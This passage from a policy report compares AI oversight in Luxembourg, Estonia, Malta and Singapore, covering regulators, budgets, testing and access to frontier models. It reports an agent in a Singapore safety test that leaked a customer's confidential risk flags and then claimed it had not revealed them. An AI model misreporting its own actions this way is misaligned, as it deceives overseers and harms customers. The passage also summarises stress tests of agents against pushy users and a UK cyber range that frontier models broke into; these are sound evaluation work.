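| Financial regulator (CSSF) | AI sold or used by the firms it supervises |
| Insurance regulator (CAA) | AI sold or used by the firms it supervises |
| Standards and product safety institute (ILNAS) | AI in products such as toys and lifts, and AI for critical infrastructure |
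| Utilities and telecoms regulator (ILR) | Use of critical-infrastructure AI by operators of essential or important services |
| Medicines and health products agency | AI in medical devices |
| Broadcasting authority (ALIA) | Labelling of AI-generated content, including deepfakes |

The CNPD would also coordinate the other seven, act as the single point of contact and run at least one regulatory sandbox. It would certify some high-risk systems for the police, immigration and asylum authorities, and then supervise them in use. So Luxembourg also has a dual role, but this one follows from the AI Act and does not involve promoting anyone's product.

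The government's main argument is that supervisors need to know the field in which people use the AI. An insurance supervisor, for example, already understands how insurers set prices and would have to learn only about the model. The government also wanted to avoid the expense of a new agency. Its rule for dividing the work was "no gaps, no overlaps", meaning every AI system should have exactly one supervisor.

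The bill also limits the authorities' workload in other ways. They would investigate particular cases rather than check every system before it goes on sale. If a company asks to test a high-risk system in real-world conditions and the authority does not answer within 30 days, the test is treated as approved. This is convenient for companies, but an understaffed authority could end up approving tests without anyone reading the applications.

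### What Luxembourg's regulators asked for

The CNPD had 79 staff in 2025, who work mostly on data protection. For its new AI duties, it asked for eight more posts in 2025 and another three in 2026. The utilities regulator asked for three. The government said in the bill's financial sheet that it would re-examine these 14 requests in each year's budget. It warned that the estimates could change quickly in either direction, because nobody had reliable data on how many cases to expect. It also complained of a "cruel" worldwide shortage of AI experts, so even a funded post might stay empty.

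| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNPD | €1,306,636 | €1,780,991 | €1,723,520 |
| Utilities regulator | €500,000 | €500,000 | €500,000 |
| Broadcasting authority | €41,300 | To be confirmed | To be confirmed |
| Total for 2026 and 2027, without broadcasting | | €2,280,991 | €2,223,520 |

The 2026 total includes €349,308 for permanent CNPD staff whose posts the government had apparently already authorised, so not all of it is new money. That amount would pay for about three people at the same rate as the new posts. Without it, the estimate for 2026 falls to about €1.93 million. The total also leaves out several authorities. Some had not yet asked for anything, and others manage their own finances and do not depend on the state budget in the same way.

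Nearly all the money the CNPD requested is for salaries. Its 11 new posts would cost about €116,000 each in 2026. It also asked for €144,867 for computer systems that year and €35,523 in 2027, plus €3,150 for training. It requested no money for outside security consultants, software development or research partnerships. It may be able to pay for some of these from its ordinary budget, but nothing in the estimate suggests that it plans to test advanced models. The CNPD appears to be preparing to handle complaints, inspect documents and coordinate other regulators, which is most of what the AI Act requires of it.

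The broadcasting authority's request is a better guide to the costs a smaller regulator faces. It asked for €41,300 for the first year, with €28,500 to train its staff and €12,800 for outside experts. The authority expects to need more staff and tools to detect deepfakes later, but could not yet estimate the cost of either.

### The Conseil d'État's objections

The bill has moved slowly. Six of the eight proposed authorities sent opinions on it. The financial regulator replied within a month, but the judicial control authority's opinion arrived only in January 2026. The Conseil d'État (2026), which advises on all Luxembourg legislation, gave its opinion on 10 July 2026, almost 19 months after the government introduced the bill, and raised several formal objections.

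Luxembourg's parliament normally has to vote on a bill twice, at least three months apart, but it can skip the second vote if the Conseil d'État agrees. A formal objection is a warning that the Conseil will not agree unless parliament changes the text. The objection cannot block a bill, but governments usually amend the text to avoid the delay.

The most important objection is that the bill, as the government wrote it, doesn't specify how authorities should handle related complaints. Suppose a bank and a supermarket in Luxembourg use the same hiring agent, and it rejects qualified applicants because of how they write French. One applicant complains to the financial regulator about the bank, and another complains to the CNPD about the supermarket. Both authorities would have a case, because the financial regulator would supervise any AI that a bank uses. But the bill has no rules for deciding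 which authority leads, coordinating their investigations, or preventing one from clearing the agent while the other bans it. The Conseil d'État concluded that this left complainants and companies in too much uncertainty.

The Conseil seems right that "no overlaps" is an aim and not yet a rule. The government can reply that the CNPD has the job of coordinating the authorities, and that the bill lets them share confidential information. But the bill only allows the CNPD to draw up common procedures for joint investigations, and does not require it to. It also does not say who decides if two authorities disagree.

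Meeting another of the Conseil's objections would remove this overlap. Under the AI Act, a financial regulator supervises only AI that is directly connected with financial services, such as a tool for deciding who gets a loan. The Conseil insisted that the bill include this limit, which would put the bank's hiring agent under the CNPD. Supervision would still overlap for a product that several kinds of regulated firm use in their main business, such as a risk-scoring tool sold to both banks and insurers.

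The Conseil's remaining formal objections are more technical:

- The bill names both the product safety institute and a government data commissariat as notifying authorities, without dividing the work between them.
- It lets every market surveillance authority write its own investigation rules, although Luxembourg's constitution allows only certain public bodies to make regulations.
- It contains inaccurate references to other laws, to which the Conseil will formally object unless parliament corrects them.

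The medicines and health products agency, which is supposed to supervise AI in medical devices, also did not yet exist, and parliament could not solve that by amending the AI bill. The government had proposed the agency in a separate bill, number 8491, and the Conseil said it would not waive the second vote on the AI bill until that law was in force. Dividing the work among many authorities therefore means that a delay in setting up one can delay all the others.

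Luxembourg's AI bill, bill 8476, was still before parliament in July 2026 and needed substantial changes. Companies in Luxembourg must follow the parts of the AI Act that already apply, because EU regulations take effect without a national law. But the CNPD cannot use the bill's powers and penalties until parliament passes it. The EU has postponed most high-risk rules to December 2027, which gives Luxembourg another chance to be ready on time.

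### Estonia: no law in force

Estonia was further behind than Malta or Luxembourg, despite its reputation for digital government. In *Answer to request* (2026), a letter of 17 February to the Polish website GDPR.PL, the Estonian Data Protection Authority said that Estonia had no specific national legislation on AI in force and had not yet enacted the implementing law that the AI Act calls for. It referred the website to the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs for information about future legislation.

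Estonia's government has chosen the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA) to lead AI oversight. The choice fits the AI Act, which borrows the idea of a market surveillance authority from existing EU product law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The TTJA already checks products and protects consumers, so its inspectors should know how to order a test, obtain a technical file and take a product off the market. They are less likely to know whether a company had a lawful reason to train a model on personal data.

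The AI Act requires member states to use their data protection authority, or a body that meets equivalent conditions, to supervise many sensitive high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement, migration and justice. Estonia's data protection inspectorate is therefore the obvious choice for this work, as the data protection commissioner was in Malta. An Estonian company that sells an identity-checking system to both shops and the police could then have to deal with the inspectorate and another authority. Estonia's implementing law would need a rule for such overlaps, which Luxembourg's bill lacks.

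Estonia's legal system does not allow the usual kind of administrative fine. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation therefore lets Estonia's inspectorate impose fines through misdemeanour proceedings, and the lawmakers who write the country's AI law have to find a similar solution for the AI Act's fines.

Estonia had no national AI oversight law in force by February 2026, so it had not created any posts or budget under one. Its regulators may still have had people working on AI, since both can prepare with their existing staff. Any figure for new posts in a draft law would be a request, like Luxembourg's, rather than a count of the people the TTJA had hired.

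Larger states were late too. The Czech government was about to discuss its implementing bill in November 2026, more than a year after the EU's deadline, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026). Germany's government draft was only starting to go through the legislature in March, when *Germany's AI Implementation Act* (2026), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, described it. Size cannot fully explain the delays, since Malta finished first and Germany missed the deadline, though small administrations may find new EU laws especially burdensome.

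### The three side by side

| | Malta | Luxembourg | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Regulations in place since 2025 | Bill 8476 before parliament in July 2026, with formal objections | No implementing law in force in February 2026 |
| Market surveillance authorities | MDIA for most systems, data protection commissioner for the rest | Eight proposed, coordinated by the CNPD | TTJA to lead, with a likely role for the data protection inspectorate |
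| Total staff of lead authority | 44 in 2025, about 16 of them technical or specialised | 79 in 2025 | Not comparable: the TTJA's staff cover many other fields |
| New AI posts | Part of an increase of 12, with no breakdown | 14 requested: 11 at the CNPD and 3 at the utilities regulator | None under an implementing law |
| New money for AI | €2.5 million in 2025, apparently mostly for schemes and promotion | €2.28 million requested for 2026, including some existing staff | None under an implementing law |
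| Lead authority's other duties | Innovation support, digital skills, identity wallet, cybersecurity, data sharing | Data protection | Consumer protection, product safety and technical regulation |

The MDIA's €2.5 million is not comparable to Luxembourg's €2.28 million, because the MDIA's money mainly funds innovation while Luxembourg's mainly funds regulators. The staff totals don't allow a comparison either, since neither includes a count of people who supervise AI. It is more useful to compare Luxembourg with larger countries that have also estimated what the AI Act will cost them.

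Luxembourg's estimate for 2026 comes to €3.35 per resident. At that rate, Germany, with 83.5 million residents, would spend about €280 million a year. If it also matched Luxembourg's 14 posts in proportion to population, it would need about 1,700 new officials, twelve times the 140 people who work in the EU's AI Office. Germany needs far less money and staff per resident than Luxembourg because much of the cost is fixed.

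The Czech figures also suggest that AI oversight staff grows more slowly with population than ordinary bureaucracies do. Domácí Politika reports that the Czech ministry of industry expects its law to cost over 207 million crowns (roughly €8.5 million) by 2028 and to require at least 24 new posts at the telecoms office that will lead oversight. The Czech Republic has 16 times as many people as Luxembourg but would create less than twice as many posts. If AI staff grew with population as ordinary bureaucracies do, it would need eight times as many as Luxembourg. The total cost to 2028 would be under 80 cents per Czech resident, less than a quarter of what Luxembourg expects to spend per resident in a single year.

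Different officials made these two estimates in different ways, and both are likely to change. The Czech figure covers only one office's new posts, and Luxembourg's leaves out its financial regulators. Still, correcting for these gaps would have to change the numbers a great deal to eliminate the difference. The cost of supervising AI appears to depend much less on population than most government costs do.

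Luxembourg's estimate is slightly more than the cost of the hypothetical team of twenty frontier-model specialists. But the money would pay for people to supervise AI systems across the whole economy, and very few of them would have time to study a frontier model. To do both, Luxembourg would have to spend roughly twice as much and find another twenty specialists.

### One authority or eight?

Most EU countries have chosen a design closer to Luxembourg's. According to interface, a think tank, nearly all of the 19 that had named or proposed their authorities by early 2026 divided market surveillance between several regulators. Only Poland and Lithuania chose a single authority. Malta has two, although the MDIA handles most of the work. Germany's draft is a compromise that makes the Federal Network Agency the default authority and assigns particular sectors to specialist regulators.

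Dividing AI oversight among eight authorities repeats the fixed cost of expertise within Luxembourg, because each authority needs somebody who can tell whether a developer's test results are convincing. Luxembourg would struggle to find eight such people. Dividing the work makes sense in Germany, where each regulator can hire its own AI team.

Luxembourg's expertise will probably be less scattered than its legal powers. The CNPD made 11 of the 14 requests for posts, so the other authorities may rely on its staff for the technical part of their cases. This could work well. For example, a CNPD engineer could explain how a lending tool worked, and a banking supervisor would then decide whether it was fair. But the bill does not guarantee the other authorities any of the CNPD's time. The CNPD could easily become overloaded, particularly if several authorities needed help with the same model at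 once.

Malta, by contrast, can keep its engineers together and rarely has to decide which authority should handle a case, but the engineers have to learn about banking, medicine and machinery from other people. Under its strategic plan, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) could meet its annual target for collaboration with national authorities by holding four meetings. Four meetings a year are unlikely to be enough once the MDIA has to judge whether a hospital's diagnostic tool is safe.

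Malta is also more exposed when skilled staff leave. A bank or technology company could hire two or three of the best specialists at the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) and damage its work on AI, cybersecurity and data sharing at the same time. The MDIA intends to write a succession plan to reduce the loss of knowledge, and to track how many employees it keeps. It also wants to work more closely with regulators in other small EU states. Regulators there face the same difficulty and might share what they learn about a product.

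A country with only a few AI specialists would probably do best to keep them in one team and let sector regulators make the decisions that depend on knowledge of their fields. Luxembourg could do this by requiring the CNPD to support the other authorities and giving it enough staff to do so. Malta could do it by formally involving its financial and medical regulators in the relevant cases. Either approach would cost less than eight separate teams.

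Malta would still need to separate its promotional work from its investigations. Luxembourg's data protection law, which the Chambre des Députés reprinted with the bill, bars the CNPD board member who leads an investigation from sitting or voting when the board decides the case. The MDIA could adapt this rule by barring anyone who has advised a company from investigating it. With so few specialists, it would sometimes have no eligible investigator and would have to borrow one from another authority or country.

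## How does Singapore supervise AI from outside the EU?

Unlike EU members, Singapore has no AI Act to enforce and cannot ask the European Commission for help. It relies mainly on existing laws that cover common harms and adds voluntary guidelines for AI, as *Where Is Singapore’s AI Regulation Headed?* explained in Issues in Science and Technology in 2025. At the World Economic Forum that year, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong called this a "very light touch in terms of regulation". The government puts much of its effort into testing AI and encouraging companies to test their own systems.

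### Who does what

Six bodies share most of the work.

| Body | Work on AI | Power over companies |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) | Sets policy and answers to parliament | Proposes legislation |
| Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Writes guidance and leads the AI Safety Institute's policy and foreign partnerships | Oversees online safety rules for certain social media services and app stores |
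| AI Verify Foundation | Promotes AI testing and plans to accredit outside testers | None |
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Tests models and agents, and studies AI's effects on society | None |
| Cyber Security Agency (CSA) | Leads the assessment of AI-enabled cyber threats | Can direct owners of critical infrastructure to act |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) | Has consulted on guidelines for AI risk in finance | Supervises banks and other financial firms |

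IMDA is involved in three of these. Besides its own work, it is the lead agency for the AI Safety Institute, and the AI Verify Foundation is its non-profit subsidiary, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). IMDA is also responsible for developing Singapore's technology and media industries, so it is both regulator and promoter, much like Malta's authority. This conflict would matter more if Singapore made its AI guidance binding, because while the guidance is voluntary, IMDA rarely has to decide against a firm it has helped.

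The government designated an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, as Singapore's AI Safety Institute. The centre does the technical work with IMDA. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, IMDA and the National Research Foundation granted the centre $50 million in funding from October 2022. That is about $8 per resident in total, but it also pays for university research on privacy and trust technologies, commercial products, a data-sharing sandbox and the training of 100 researchers. The institute does not give its own share of the grant or its staff numbers.

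The institute's publications give a rough idea of who does the testing. Its 2026 study with South Korea has eight authors, four of whom worked at the Singapore institute. One of the four, Akriti Vij, is listed as an IMDA employee on a study with Canada from the same spring. Some people apparently work for both organizations, as officials in Luxembourg often do.

A university is a sensible place for a small state to put its testers. Small civil services lose specialists because they offer too few promotions, and a university eases that problem by letting researchers publish and build a career. But a university centre cannot demand documents from a developer, and it would have to go through IMDA or the ministry if it found something alarming.

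### How the voluntary tools work

In 2019 Singapore published its first Model AI Governance Framework, a set of voluntary guidelines for companies. In 2022 it added AI Verify, a testing framework with software that companies can use on their own AI systems. AI Verify covers 11 principles, including transparency, safety and security. Its software runs technical tests for three of the 11: fairness, explainability and robustness. For a principle like transparency, a company needs other evidence, such as records of what it tells users. Project Moonshot, an open-source tool, is better suited to chatbots and agents, and the institute has used it to test agents in several languages.

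Suppose an online shop in Singapore wants an agent built on an American model to handle refunds. The shop decides whether to test the agent and can run the test itself. The AI Safety Institute has used its own software to test agents on almost exactly this job, so its method shows what a careful test would involve. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail.

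1. The tester builds a mock shop with a refund policy, customer records, order history and billing data. The test customer has an internal risk flag, so the agent has to pass her case to a supervisor without telling her about the flag.
2. A second AI model plays the customer, because the agent may ask questions that a fixed script could not answer.
3. The tester writes yes-or-no criteria, between 5 and 15 for each task. Some check whether the agent did the job correctly, and others check whether it kept sensitive information safe.
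4. An AI judge marks each criterion after reading the full record of what the agent did, including its database searches and emails.
5. The report gives the share of individual criteria that the agent met, and the share of runs in which it met all of them.

In one run, the agent noted that it must not share the customer's risk flags. It included them in its message to her, then reported that it had not revealed them. A tester who read only the agent's summary would have missed the leak.

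After a result like this, the shop could hide the risk flags from the agent, have an employee check its messages, or choose a different model. It could also launch the agent anyway. Since testing is voluntary, the shop does not have to show the result to a regulator, and the American developer may never hear about it. Data protection law could still apply if the agent leaked a real customer's information.

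A refund agent probably does not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, so a shop in Malta would not have to run this kind of test either. The difference between Singapore and the EU would be much larger for a hiring or lending agent once the EU's high-risk rules start.

A company that tests its own product also has an incentive to choose easy tests. Singapore plans to address this through the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which the digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced in May 2026. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*, the programme will recognise competent outside testers and set out what good testing looks like. The foundation planned to launch it in the third quarter of the year. Accreditation should help a hospital or bank find a tester it can trust, but it doesn't address companies that would rather not know about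 their products' flaws.

### Guidance for chatbots and agents

Singapore extended its framework to generative AI in May 2024, with a focus on accountability, transparency and public trust. IMDA's voluntary chatbot guidelines also recommend that companies explain what their chatbot can do, where it fails and which safeguards it has.

The newest guidance, which IMDA launched in Davos on 22 January 2026, covers agents, or AI systems that can plan and act by themselves. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) summarises its four parts: limit the risks in advance, keep humans accountable, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly. Under the guidance, a company should have a human review any high-stakes or irreversible action and tell people at the start that they are dealing with an agent. At the online shop, for example, an employee might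 approve every refund above $500.

The guidance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The guidance covers organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, even if they bought the agent from someone else. It therefore mostly addresses the business using the agent, which may have only ten employees, rather than the developer that trained the model.

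Voluntary guidance can at least be changed quickly, which is an advantage when the technology changes every few months. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA issued an updated version of the agent framework on 20 May, four months after the launch. The EU took about eight months to pass the Digital Omnibus.

The government has been vague about when guidance should become law. Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked in May 2026 what would lead it to turn the agent framework into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) promised to monitor how companies used agents and adjust the framework as necessary, but did not say what would lead it to make the standards enforceable. Another member had asked in February how the ministry would audit models for compliance with the framework. MDDI answered that testing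 standards were still developing, and pointed to the voluntary guidelines and AI Verify.

In July MDDI gave a better defence of starting with guidelines. It said that sector guidelines may not be compulsory at first but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. This is a reasonable way to write rules for something nobody has regulated before. But regulators get that feedback only if companies tell them what went wrong, and a company with an embarrassing test result has little reason to report it.

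### Laws that can reach a foreign company

The ministry's main argument against a general AI law is that existing laws already cover many of the risks. MDDI (2025) named the personal data, workplace fairness and broadcasting laws in October 2025 and added several more in its 2026 answers.

| Law or code | What it covers | Who mainly has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Online Criminal Harms Act | Online crime, including AI-enabled scams | The police, who can disrupt the activity |
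| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act | Generated or manipulated content about candidates during elections | Whoever publishes the content |
| Codes of Practice for Online Safety | Harmful content, especially for children | Designated social media services, including X, and designated app stores |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act | Online harassment and intimate image abuse, among other harms | A new Online Safety Commission, to which victims can turn |
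| Personal Data Protection Act | Misuse of personal data | Organisations that handle the data |
| Workplace Fairness Act | Unfair employment decisions | Employers, including those that use AI tools |
| Cybersecurity Act | Security of critical computer systems | The owners of those systems, on the CSA's orders if necessary |

In July 2026 the ministry still described the Workplace Fairness Act as upcoming. Courts can also apply ordinary contract law and tort law, which covers harm caused by carelessness. MDDI told parliament in May that the government was still studying whether these laws leave gaps when a model causes serious harm despite reasonable precautions.

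The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which regulates financial services, has detailed knowledge of the firms that use AI, but its AI rules are softer than its banking rules. It has consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, which the ministry lists among the sector guidelines that complement the law. The guidelines would affect an American developer only indirectly, through the banks that buy its model.

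Almost all of these laws apply to a particular use of AI or to the person harmed by it. If the hiring agent that gave lower scores to Maltese speakers of English did the same to Singaporeans, the employer would have to answer for its hiring decisions under the Workplace Fairness Act, whether or not it understood the agent. The American developer would have no comparable duty, and Singapore has no AI Office it can ask for the model's documentation.

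### The Grok case

A developer is easier to reach when it also runs a social media platform. In January 2026 users were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexual images of real women and children without their consent. The images spread on Musk's platform X, where Grok has an account. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok.

Singapore chose to talk to X. IMDA said on 20 January that X was a designated service and had to curb harmful content, according to Singapore Law Watch's *S'pore in talks with X*. Two weeks later He Ting Ru, a member of parliament, asked how many cases had led to directions against X, what would happen if X disobeyed, and whether the government would consider a ban. MDDI replied that the police had received no reports about such images and that IMDA was engaging X. It did not mention any direction, penalty or plan for a ban.

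By then, X had stopped its Grok account from producing the images anywhere in the world. Singapore deserves little credit for that, since many governments were complaining and two of its neighbours had already blocked Grok. But Singaporeans kept access to Grok, and the worst content on X presumably became rarer without a legal fight.

The change did not fully solve the problem, because Grok also has its own app and website. The Star's *Singapore users flocking to Elon Musk’s Grok despite deepfake controversy* (2026) reported that image features X had restricted were still available there after X's announcement of 15 January. The online safety codes apply to designated social media services and app stores, and it is not clear that a separate chatbot app is either. IMDA may best be able to regulate the app through the store that distributes it, but that would not help with the website.

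MDDI said in February that the government would set up the Online Safety Commission by June, and that the new online safety act would let victims of intimate image abuse seek redress. This could help someone whose picture is already online, but it would not let the government inspect the next version of Grok before it comes out.

### No duty on frontier models as such

None of the laws the ministry lists applies to a model because of how capable it is. A developer does not have to tell Singapore that it is training a frontier model, assess the model for systemic risk, or let the AI Safety Institute test it. When considering new regulation, the ministry looks at how people deploy a technology, what harm it may cause, and whether existing measures work. This approach leaves room for rules on frontier models, but it starts with how people use them.

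The government's tone changed during 2026 more than its law did. In September Teo compared AI with civil aviation, where thousands of standards cover everything from building aircraft to managing airports. *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (Lee, 2026) quotes her as writing, "In time to come, we will need similar set-ups for AI." Her more modest immediate plans were for better testing, stronger technical skills and practical guidance.

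By October Teo was calling AI companies' safeguards insufficient. She said malicious users could get around content filters and identity checks by switching to openly available models, according to CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026). Four days later CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering further measures as systems became more autonomous. A new duty might follow, but it would probably cover high-risk uses first. Open models also limit what a duty on developers could achieve, because a company cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

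### What the institute has tested

The study with South Korea is the most detailed test that the institute has run itself and published. The two countries each wrote six tasks, such as onboarding new employees, booking flights and answering customers. Each country built its own version of the test and ran all twelve tasks ten times on each of three AI agents, for a total of 720 runs. The table shows how often an agent completed the task correctly without mishandling any information.

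| Tasks | Who ran them | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | Singapore | 16.7% | 58.3% | 23.3% |
| Singapore's | South Korea | 15.0% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| South Korea's | Singapore | 21.4% | 36.4% | 19.2% |
| South Korea's | South Korea | 20.0% | 31.7% | 18.3% |

The agents usually failed by making one or two mistakes in a long task. Across the four sets of runs, they met 74% to 94% of the correctness criteria and 80% to 100% of the safety criteria. But a single mistake can be enough to leak a password. In Singapore's version of a delivery enquiry, a pushy customer asked for confidential details about the shop's suppliers. Models A and C did everything else in the task correctly, but none of their runs was fully safe.

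Model B's scores show a risk of turning such tests into law. On Singapore's tasks, it succeeded 58.3% of the time in Singapore's version and 35.0% in South Korea's, even though the two institutes had agreed on the tasks and the criteria. The gap is probably too large to be chance. If both countries required agents to pass at least half the time, Model B would be legal only in Singapore.

The same AI model played the customers and marked the results, and people checked a 10% sample of the runs. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala et al., 2026), from the institute's study with Canada, found AI judges unreliable on advice in regulated fields such as finance, though better at spotting obvious harms like violence. It is much easier to judge whether an email contains a password than whether a pension recommendation is sound. So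 the data-leakage results are fairly believable, but MAS could not safely use the same method to judge an AI financial adviser.

The institute also does work that larger countries have less reason to do. In late 2024, IMDA and the non-profit Humane Intelligence had over 350 people in nine countries test four models for biased stereotypes, in English and regional languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* calls this the first multicultural and multilingual challenge of its kind. In a second challenge in 2026, participants from 14 countries looked for data leaks in AI apps. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

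Singapore also leads some of the international joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading those tests also ran the models, while Kenya's institute mostly contributed tasks and data. A small state can therefore be one of the countries that design and run the tests, at least if it is as rich as Singapore.

### Does voluntary testing win cooperation?

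The usual argument for Singapore's approach is that a country of six million cannot force an American developer to do much, but can persuade it to cooperate by being useful and easy to work with. If this is right, the voluntary approach should get Singapore something it could not get as an ordinary customer, such as early access to a model, a version without safeguards, or the developer's own test results.

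The institute's published tests show little sign of this. In the South Korean study, it reached the three agents through APIs, the standard connections that let software use a model over the internet. Any business can usually buy the same kind of access to models on sale. The study does not name the models, so a bank choosing one cannot tell which leaked the most, and the developers face no public pressure to improve. The institutes may have shared the results with the developers privately.

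Ordinary access helps the institute stay independent. Adan and colleagues define independent evaluation partly by whether testers can publish their findings without undue influence from the developer, and a tester that buys access like everyone else owes the developer no favours. But ordinary access also limits what testers can find out. The institute cannot look inside a closed model, see how the model behaves without safeguards, or test a model before it goes on sale.

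Anthropic's Mythos was a harder test of the argument in spring 2026. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. On 5 May, MDDI told parliament that the government had no access to Mythos, could not test it, and knew of no local bank that had it. Singapore had to rely on published evaluations, threat intelligence, and its contacts with AI companies and with partners who had access.

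From this evidence the ministry concluded that Mythos was "part of a continuum rather than a step change". It may have been right, since it could point to a more widely available OpenAI model with comparable abilities. But others had done the testing, and Singapore could not check their work, even though the answer mattered to its power stations and banks.

Developers sometimes agree to give access before a law compels them, as Anthropic did with the EU. But Anthropic knew that the Commission would soon have the power to require access, and it had no such reason to give Singapore early access.

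Singapore has since tried to negotiate better terms. TechNode Global reported that in June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to study how governments could get access to frontier models for safety testing, and to write a white paper about it. This is some progress, and Microsoft would have been unlikely to sign the agreement with a government that was suing it. But the agreement does not grant access, which Singapore can get only with the consent of the companies that build the models.

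Those companies may not be free to consent, because neither goodwill nor a Singaporean law could make an American company break a US government order. In July a member of parliament asked what Singapore would do about a US order barring foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. MDDI replied that export controls and geopolitics would continue to shape access to frontier AI, and that Singapore would use models from several providers.

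When Singapore cannot supervise a model, it can still protect the systems the model might attack. On the day of the Mythos answer, the CSA was due to write to the boards of all companies that own critical infrastructure, telling them to review their defences against AI. MAS had already called in the heads of major financial institutions. The government was also building its own AI tools to find and fix weaknesses, partly to avoid depending on a single supplier. These measures work against any model, including ones that criminals download for free, and the CSA can back them with orders.

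By the same reasoning, binding AI rules would help Singapore most if they required banks, hospitals and large employers to test the AI they use for important decisions, keep the results and show them to a regulator on request. These organisations are already in Singapore and mostly cannot leave, and they would then have good reason to refuse a model whose developer would not answer their questions.

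## What does testing a frontier model take, and can small states share the work?

Singapore could not test Anthropic's Mythos model in May 2026 because it did not have access. Besides access, an evaluation needs a safe place to run the model, specialists who can draw out its capabilities, computing power, and time to start again whenever the developer changes the model.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, has all of these. On 1 December 2026 it reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The test cost very little to run, but few governments could have built it.

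### The cost of one test

The test, Zero Energy, is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model tries to break into. AISI's earlier ranges each had a planted weakness for the model to find. Zero Energy has none, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and security experts reviewed its design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

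| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

If the medians are close to the averages, all 23 successful runs together cost around $7,000 in model usage. Malta could easily afford that and could also afford to repeat the runs, which matters because a few attempts can mislead. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. Twelve runs are enough to show that the model usually succeeds, but distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 99% one would take many more.

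The network took five months to design, build and secure. AISI worked on it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. If five people worked on it full time, their salaries would come to about €240,000 at the €116,000 per post that Luxembourg's data protection authority budgeted. That is roughly forty times the cost of the successful runs. The true figure could be much higher, because this estimate leaves out SpecterOps's work and the NCSC's time.

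Even with all this help, AISI made a setup error that gave the models more starting access than it intended. The models might well have succeeded anyway, but a less experienced team might not have noticed the error or known how much to discount the result.

### Access to the model, and to the company

According to Constantin, AISI spent 10 to 13 November testing a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards, before OpenAI launched the model. Only OpenAI could supply this version. With the safeguards on, the test would partly have measured how often the model refuses to help, which is a separate question.

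AISI also had to work quickly. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours add up to about 185 hours, nearly twice the number of hours in four days, so it must have done several runs at once. A regulator that began designing its test on 10 November would not have had it ready by the 13th.

Evaluators need access to the company as well as the model to answer some questions. One is how much AI is speeding up a developer's own research, which affects how soon a supervisor should expect the next big jump in capability. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks studying this at Anthropic, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before on tasks with clear answers.

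METR measured progress with a scale that combines many benchmark scores, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that these unreleased models make it very hard to argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who saw only the public models could still make that argument. A regulator that tested only products on sale could therefore have reached the wrong conclusion, even if it ran its tests correctly.

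Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied heavily on evidence that outsiders could not see, including internal tests and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was too small and its questions too coarse. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But with access to the private version of the report and other internal data, METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

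This kind of work takes few people. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held some fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work came to about 27 person-weeks, which would cost some €60,000 at Luxembourg's rate. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models for the project.

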